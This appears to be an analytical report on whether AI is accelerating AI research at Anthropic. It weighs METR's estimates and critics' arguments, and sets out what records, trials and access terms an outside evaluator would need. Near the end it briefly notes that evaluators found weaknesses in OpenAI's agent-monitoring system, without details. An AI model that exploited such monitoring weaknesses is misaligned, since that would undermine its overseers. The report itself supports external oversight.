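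The next few models added little information. Opus 4.7, also released in April, was only about a point above the old trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that neither model was more capable than Mythos Preview. In July Anthropic judged that Opus 5 didn't cross the threshold and wasn't close to being able to replace the company's researchers. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would be without AI.

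The estimates then rose. The commentator thezvi reports a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the card for Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 times from the card for Haiku 5.5. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR estimated in November that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because of these models.

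METR also compared the August risk report with a private version and other internal data. KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that METR thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time. In a 5 November statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised the company's own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

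### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but calls that number very uncertain. Whether this meets Anthropic's threshold depends on which comparison is used.

If the old rate of progress was 1, the new rate is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would now run at 1.18, and AI makes it 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6 times as fast. For AI to double the pace on the same assumption, the total acceleration would have to be about 2.7, which is near the top of METR's interval. But if problems have become harder, so that progress without AI would have slowed to 0.9, the same 1.9 means that AI has more than doubled the pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR could therefore reasonably think that Anthropic has crossed the threshold even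 though the central estimate is below two.

A company's models may also start improving faster because it is catching up with its competitors. On Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's best models improved by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They then improved by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast and close to Anthropic's own figure. But Sonnet 4.5 was 5 points below the industry's trend and Fable 5 was roughly on it, while the trend hardly changed. By September 2026, when Fable 5.1 scored 164, Anthropic's ratio had fallen to about 1.4. These ratios are rough because they use only the first and last models of each period. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its progress should slow now that it has reached the industry's trend. If AI is driving the acceleration, Anthropic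 should keep pulling ahead of the old industry trend, unless its competitors accelerate too.

The dates don't fit an explanation based on autonomous AI researchers either. AECI's faster growth began around October 2025, but by Anthropic's automation index, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's research as late as February 2026. Early gains from AI must therefore have come from AI helping people. This is consistent with METR's interviews, in which staff said that AI still contributed mainly as an assistant.

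According to Infobae's summary, METR also cautions that AECI may exaggerate the general improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Allowing for all its doubts, METR thinks the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

### Naam's case that research tasks show no take-off

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, prefers to measure AI on the work that developers give it. OpenAI has released data on how its agents perform on its own research tasks. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam reads the data as showing that the length of tasks that the agents complete 80 per cent of the time stayed flat from January to July 2026. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas in Cunningham and colleagues' central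 calculation it would have to be less than twice as strong.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data up to October and finds that the 80 per cent horizon grew after June, but far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. He thinks benchmarks exaggerate progress because they favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong and leave out the messier parts of real work.

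OpenAI's figures have the same selection problem as Anthropic's success rates, because staff may give better agents harder work. Suppose that in January staff delegate only clearly specified tasks, and agents complete 80 per cent of those that would take a person an hour. By July the agents complete 90 per cent of clear one-hour tasks and 65 per cent of vague ones, and vague tasks make up 40 per cent of the total. Their overall success rate is

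(0.6 × 90) + (0.4 × 65) = 80 per cent

so the horizon is still one hour, although the agents have improved. OpenAI could check for this by giving January's tasks to July's agents.

The economist Noah Smith compares the two sides in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on his blog Noahpinion. The main evidence against Naam is METR's report, which covers Anthropic. Naam used hardly any Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparable figures. Naam and METR could both be right, since agents that can't finish longer tasks alone may still save researchers a great deal of time. Smith also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from poor to excellent very quickly. Patel's argument is a reason to expect AI to improve suddenly at research, but it doesn't show that this has begun.

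### How fourfold output can leave the trend almost unchanged

In March 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI multiplied their output by about four, and in April the company found no twofold acceleration due to AI. Both could be correct. The calculations in the table start from the staff's estimate, except in the last column, which assumes the true gain is half that size.

| | Staff are right | True gain is twofold |
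|---|---|---|
| Researchers' output on work AI helps with | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| A quarter of their work is no faster | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| Computing power for experiments is fixed | 1.32 | 1.17 |
| Growth of the capability index | 1.13 | 1.07 |

The second row uses Amdahl's law. The third gives researchers' work a weight of one third in total research effort, and the last uses the earlier calibration's assumption that better methods account for 7 of the index's 17 points of annual growth. The other 10 come from using more computation to train models, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase. For the index to grow twice as fast with computation still contributing 10 points, methods would have to contribute 24 instead of 7, so research would have to advance about 3.4 times as fast.

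Overstatement is the easiest of these explanations to test, because a small randomised trial would reveal it. By October, the average self-reported gain with Anthropic's best internal model was about 12 times, roughly double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence. If they are accurate and only staff work faster, total effort would be multiplied by only about 2.3 (12 to the power of one third).

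If stages of research that haven't changed are slowing it down, project records should show coding time falling while the time spent on decisions and reviews stays the same. If computing power is the limit, experiments should be waiting to run, and teams given more computing power should produce noticeably more.

An acceleration would fade if research problems got harder. In Jones's production function for ideas, a one-off rise in research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. If λ and β are both 1 and efficiency would otherwise triple each year, a growth rate that first jumps by 60 per cent is only 30 per cent above its old level about five months later. A sustained doubling therefore needs AI's contribution to keep growing. An evaluator could check whether problems are getting harder by tracking how much research effort, by people and AI, the same percentage gain in efficiency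 takes. According to Noahpinion's summary of their work, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more.

Delay is also plausible, because work that staff did with Mythos Preview in March couldn't have improved Mythos Preview. The use of AI in research has also grown very recently. Epoch AI reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. But as with the J-curve, delay explains a missing gain only if it implies when the gain will arrive. If delay is the explanation here, internal models should accelerate first and released models later. Anthropic's ratio rose from 1.7 to 1.9 once METR added unreleased models, which fits that prediction, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

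Public scores will provide a better test. If Anthropic's best models have improved 1.9 times as fast on the ECI since September 2025, and take three months to reach the public, its best released model should score about 178 at the start of April 2027. Epoch AI's current industry-wide trend would be at about 173 by then. One model near 173 wouldn't be conclusive, but if several more releases stayed on that trend, Anthropic would have to show from its records that its models took more than three months to reach the public, or accept that the acceleration had not lasted.

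## Choosing the records an outside evaluator should ask for

Public scores can show that a developer's models are improving faster, but most of the evidence about why is in the developer's own records. An outside evaluator with limited access can't check everything, and the developer will resist requests that take up researchers' time or could help a competitor. She should therefore ask first for the figures that would resolve the most uncertainty with the least work and risk for the developer.

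In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and with what effects. For each, they judge how hard the data would be to collect and how much companies would want to keep it secret. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that their model of the feedback loop needs. They think the biggest gaps are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending divides between people, experiments and AI, and how much AI contributes to technical advances. The table draws on both lists and puts the requests in a sensible order.

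| Request | What it would help settle | Cost in money | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff, computing power by use, and total spending | How fast research effort is growing | Low | High as totals, lower as growth rates |
| Algorithmic efficiency over time | How much progress that effort buys | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Waiting times for experiments, and how staff spend their time | Which stage of research holds up the rest | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
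| A survey of managers | Whether more researchers could make up for scarce computing power | Very low | Low |
| Origins of the latest model's improvements | How much of the progress is due to AI | Moderate | Very high |
| A trial of a new model | How much a better model adds to research | High | Low to moderate |
| Random allocation of staff and computing power | How well one can replace the other | Very high | Moderate |

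The evaluator should also write down in advance what result would change her conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of this kind, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither has proposed levels at which the measures would trigger limits.

### Records that already exist

Personnel departments already know how many people work in each role. Outside estimates usually count all employees, so hiring a large sales force looks like an expansion of research. Chan and colleagues would leave business, marketing and legal staff out of the count, along with engineers who build products on top of existing models. Cunningham and colleagues also want separate counts for researchers and engineers, and for senior and junior staff. A fall in research staff could indicate automation, but Chan and colleagues warn that staff numbers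 may stay high or even rise as long as some of the work still needs people.

The evaluator should ask how much computing power the company uses for experiments, for final training runs, and for AI doing research, and how it decides which category each job belongs in. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces huge numbers of practice answers, and the company could carelessly count this as AI doing research. A change in the classification rules between quarters could also look like a sudden rise in automation.

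Total research spending provides a second way to calculate the growth of research effort, but only with a price index. Suppose a developer's spending grew 2.4-fold in a year, with 30 per cent going on staff and 70 per cent on computing power. Pay rose by 10 per cent, and the price of computing power fell by 30 per cent. Then

price index = 1.1^0.3 × 0.7^0.7 = 0.80

growth of effort = 2.4 / 0.80 = 3.0-fold

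If algorithmic efficiency tripled in the same year, the return to research was 1. Without the price index, the evaluator would calculate ln 3 / ln 2.4 = 1.25 and overestimate the strength of the feedback loop by a quarter. No ready-made index suits AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers construct their own. An evaluator should ask for the wages and computing prices used to construct it.

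These calculations use only growth rates and shares of spending, so a developer that won't reveal how many chips it has could set its chip count for the first quarter to 100 and report later quarters relative to that. This would hide the size of its research programme without weakening the result.

To measure algorithmic efficiency, the evaluator needs to know how much computation each new model took to match an older model's score. The most accurate method requires training extra models for the measurement, but Chan and colleagues think estimates from existing training runs would still be informative. Even a list of models with their training computation and scores would help, because outsiders have had few reliable figures since 2024. The list should cover both small and large models, since some improvements save more computation in larger training runs.

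Efficiency figures don't show whether people or AI found the improvements. To find out, the evaluator could ask for a list of the changes that made the latest model better, showing how much each one helped, who proposed it and who tested it. This list would be extremely useful to a competitor, so she might have to read it on the company's premises and publish only the share of the improvement that came from AI.

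The evaluator can check whether experiments are waiting for computing power by asking for the computing cluster's logs, which usually record when a researcher submits a job and when it starts. Chan and colleagues suggest finding out how much work AI hasn't sped up by using software that classifies each researcher's on-screen activity with AI, such as writing code or reviewing an AI's output. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and staff may object to it. Running it for one week a quarter would be less intrusive and might be enough.

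### A trial of a new model

Existing records can't show what researchers would have achieved without a particular model. A developer could find out by letting chance decide when each team gets it:

1. Each team lists the projects it will start in the next 12 weeks. For each project, it states what would count as finished, how long the work should take and how much computing power it may use.
2. A random draw gives half of the teams the new model at once and the other half after 12 weeks. Until then, the second half keep the current model.
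3. The evaluator follows every project on the list, including those that teams abandon. If a project is still running after 12 weeks, she records that it took at least that long, because dropping it would remove the longest projects.
4. Reviewers who don't know which teams had the new model decide whether each result meets the definition of finished.

Teams have to list their projects before the draw. Otherwise, a team that knew it would get the model in 12 weeks might put off its hardest projects until then, and a team that already had it might choose more ambitious ones. The draw can use more than two starting dates, but the evaluator would then need methods designed for staggered adoption.

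The evaluator should randomise projects rather than people. If only one member of a project has the stronger model, the others will still use the code it writes, so comparing members will understate the gain. Where people work on several projects at once, randomising whole teams is safer, because people will carry what they learn from one project to another.

Reviewers may recognise AI-written reports by their style, so one option is to have the same AI model rewrite every report in a standard format. The evaluator should also check for faults a few months later, since a project that finished early with a serious mistake may have saved no time. Chan and colleagues suggest recording how serious each fault is and how long it took to find.

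The number of projects needed depends mostly on how much they vary in length. For the usual standard of statistical significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain,

projects in each group ≈ 15.7 × (s / ln(1 + gain))²

where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of project length. If s is 0.8, about two-thirds of projects take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as a typical one. To detect a gain in speed of 30 per cent, the trial then needs 15.7 × (0.8 / 0.262)² = 146 projects in each group.

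| Range covering two-thirds of projects, relative to a typical one | Total projects to detect a 30% gain | Total projects to detect a 15% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.6 times as long (s = 0.5) | 110 | 400 |
| 0.45 to 2.2 times (s = 0.8) | 290 | 1,030 |
| 0.4 to 2.7 times (s = 1) | 460 | 1,610 |

Using the teams' forecasts can reduce the number of projects needed. If forecast and actual lengths have a correlation of 0.6, as in METR's first trial, adjusting for the forecasts removes 36 per cent of the variation and cuts the number from 290 to about 190. Randomising whole teams raises it again, because projects in the same team tend to resemble each other. With three projects per team and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number rises by 40 per cent to about 260, or nearly 90 teams. Only a large developer could manage that with one model, so a smaller one would have to combine the results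 of several releases.

Teams can also affect one another. Suppose a team with the new model writes a tool that all the other teams start using. If teams with the model become 30 per cent faster and the others 10 per cent faster, the trial will show a gain of only 18 per cent (1.3 / 1.1). The trial will overstate the gain if teams with the model fill the shared cluster with jobs and make everyone else wait. Fixed computing budgets reduce this second problem. To detect whether benefits are spreading to other teams, the developer could give the model to a quarter of the teams in some departments and three-quarters in others, then check whether teams without it work faster in the departments where more teams have it.

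### Why the comparison shouldn't be with no AI

A trial that took AI away altogether would probably fail for the same reason as METR's second trial: people would hold back or abandon the projects where AI helps most, and the remaining projects would make AI look less useful than it is.

Comparing a new model with the previous one largely avoids this, and it also measures how much a slightly better model adds, which is what matters for the feedback loop. It doesn't measure the total benefit of AI. In principle, an evaluator could estimate that by multiplying the gains from successive models, so that ten gains of 15 per cent would make a fourfold gain, but this requires a trial for every model and similar projects each time.

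Some teams will still use the new model early. The evaluator should keep them in the group they were randomly assigned to, because they are probably the teams that expect to benefit most. If a fifth of the delayed projects use the model anyway, the measured gain shrinks by about a fifth, and the trial needs over 50 per cent more projects to detect it as reliably.

The main drawback for the developer is the delay. If the model makes teams 30 per cent faster, each team that waits 12 weeks loses the equivalent of 3.6 weeks of work at its old pace. A company competing with other developers may refuse to accept that. It would lose much less if safety checks or a shortage of chips already required a gradual rollout and it only randomized the order.

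### Asking managers about more staff and more computing power

An experiment that gives teams random amounts of research labor and computing power would show whether researchers could make up for scarce computing power if AI did far more of their work. A trial of a new model doesn't show this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest saving money by using AI in place of the extra researchers. The cheapest substitute for the experiment is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

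If doubling both researchers and computing power would multiply progress by more than the product of their separate effects, a shortage of either holds back the other. Suppose a manager estimates that doubling either one alone would multiply progress by 1.3, and doubling both would multiply it by 2. The product of the separate effects is only 1.69, so extra researchers are a poor substitute for experiments.

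However, the answers would have to be implausibly precise. The table shows how much progress extra researchers would bring while computing power stayed fixed, assuming that researchers and computing power start with equal weight and that doubling both doubles progress.

| | Elasticity of substitution 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
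| Ten times the researchers | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Few managers could tell a gain of 33 per cent from one of 47 per cent. Asking them what would happen with ten times as many researchers would separate the cases better, but hardly any manager has experienced such a change. Managers competing for chips also have a reason to say they need more. An evaluator could compare their answers with what happened to teams that got more staff or computing power.

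### What developers let evaluators see and publish

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of risks from AI agents, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. This kind of access lets an evaluator test what a model can do, but not measure how much research a company gets from it.

METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic went much further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public and did so extensively, but METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR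 also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, among other material, so outsiders can't check what might slow the acceleration.

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which was less sure than the public one that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed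 the company's early-warning threshold. When a developer says it is below a threshold, an evaluator should therefore ask for the estimate and its range.

Anthropic could still veto an October review of another part of the same risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they expect different terms in future.

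In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the content. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

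An evaluator can calculate algorithmic efficiency without seeing a model's architecture. But a list of the changes that improved the latest model would probably reveal some of that architecture, so the most direct evidence of AI's contribution may stay secret. We also don't know yet how narrow the redactions will be. In the November report, Anthropic removed information because it could help other developers go faster, which is a much broader reason than protecting customers or legal advice. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says this study began well before the new arrangement and is separate from it.

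Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the August report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will see more and won't need permission. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

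OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses, but a security test doesn't require records of staff, spending or research output.

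METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. An evaluator who wants to measure productivity should also agree with the developer, before seeing any figures, on which growth rates she may publish, so that the developer can't decide what to withhold based on the results.
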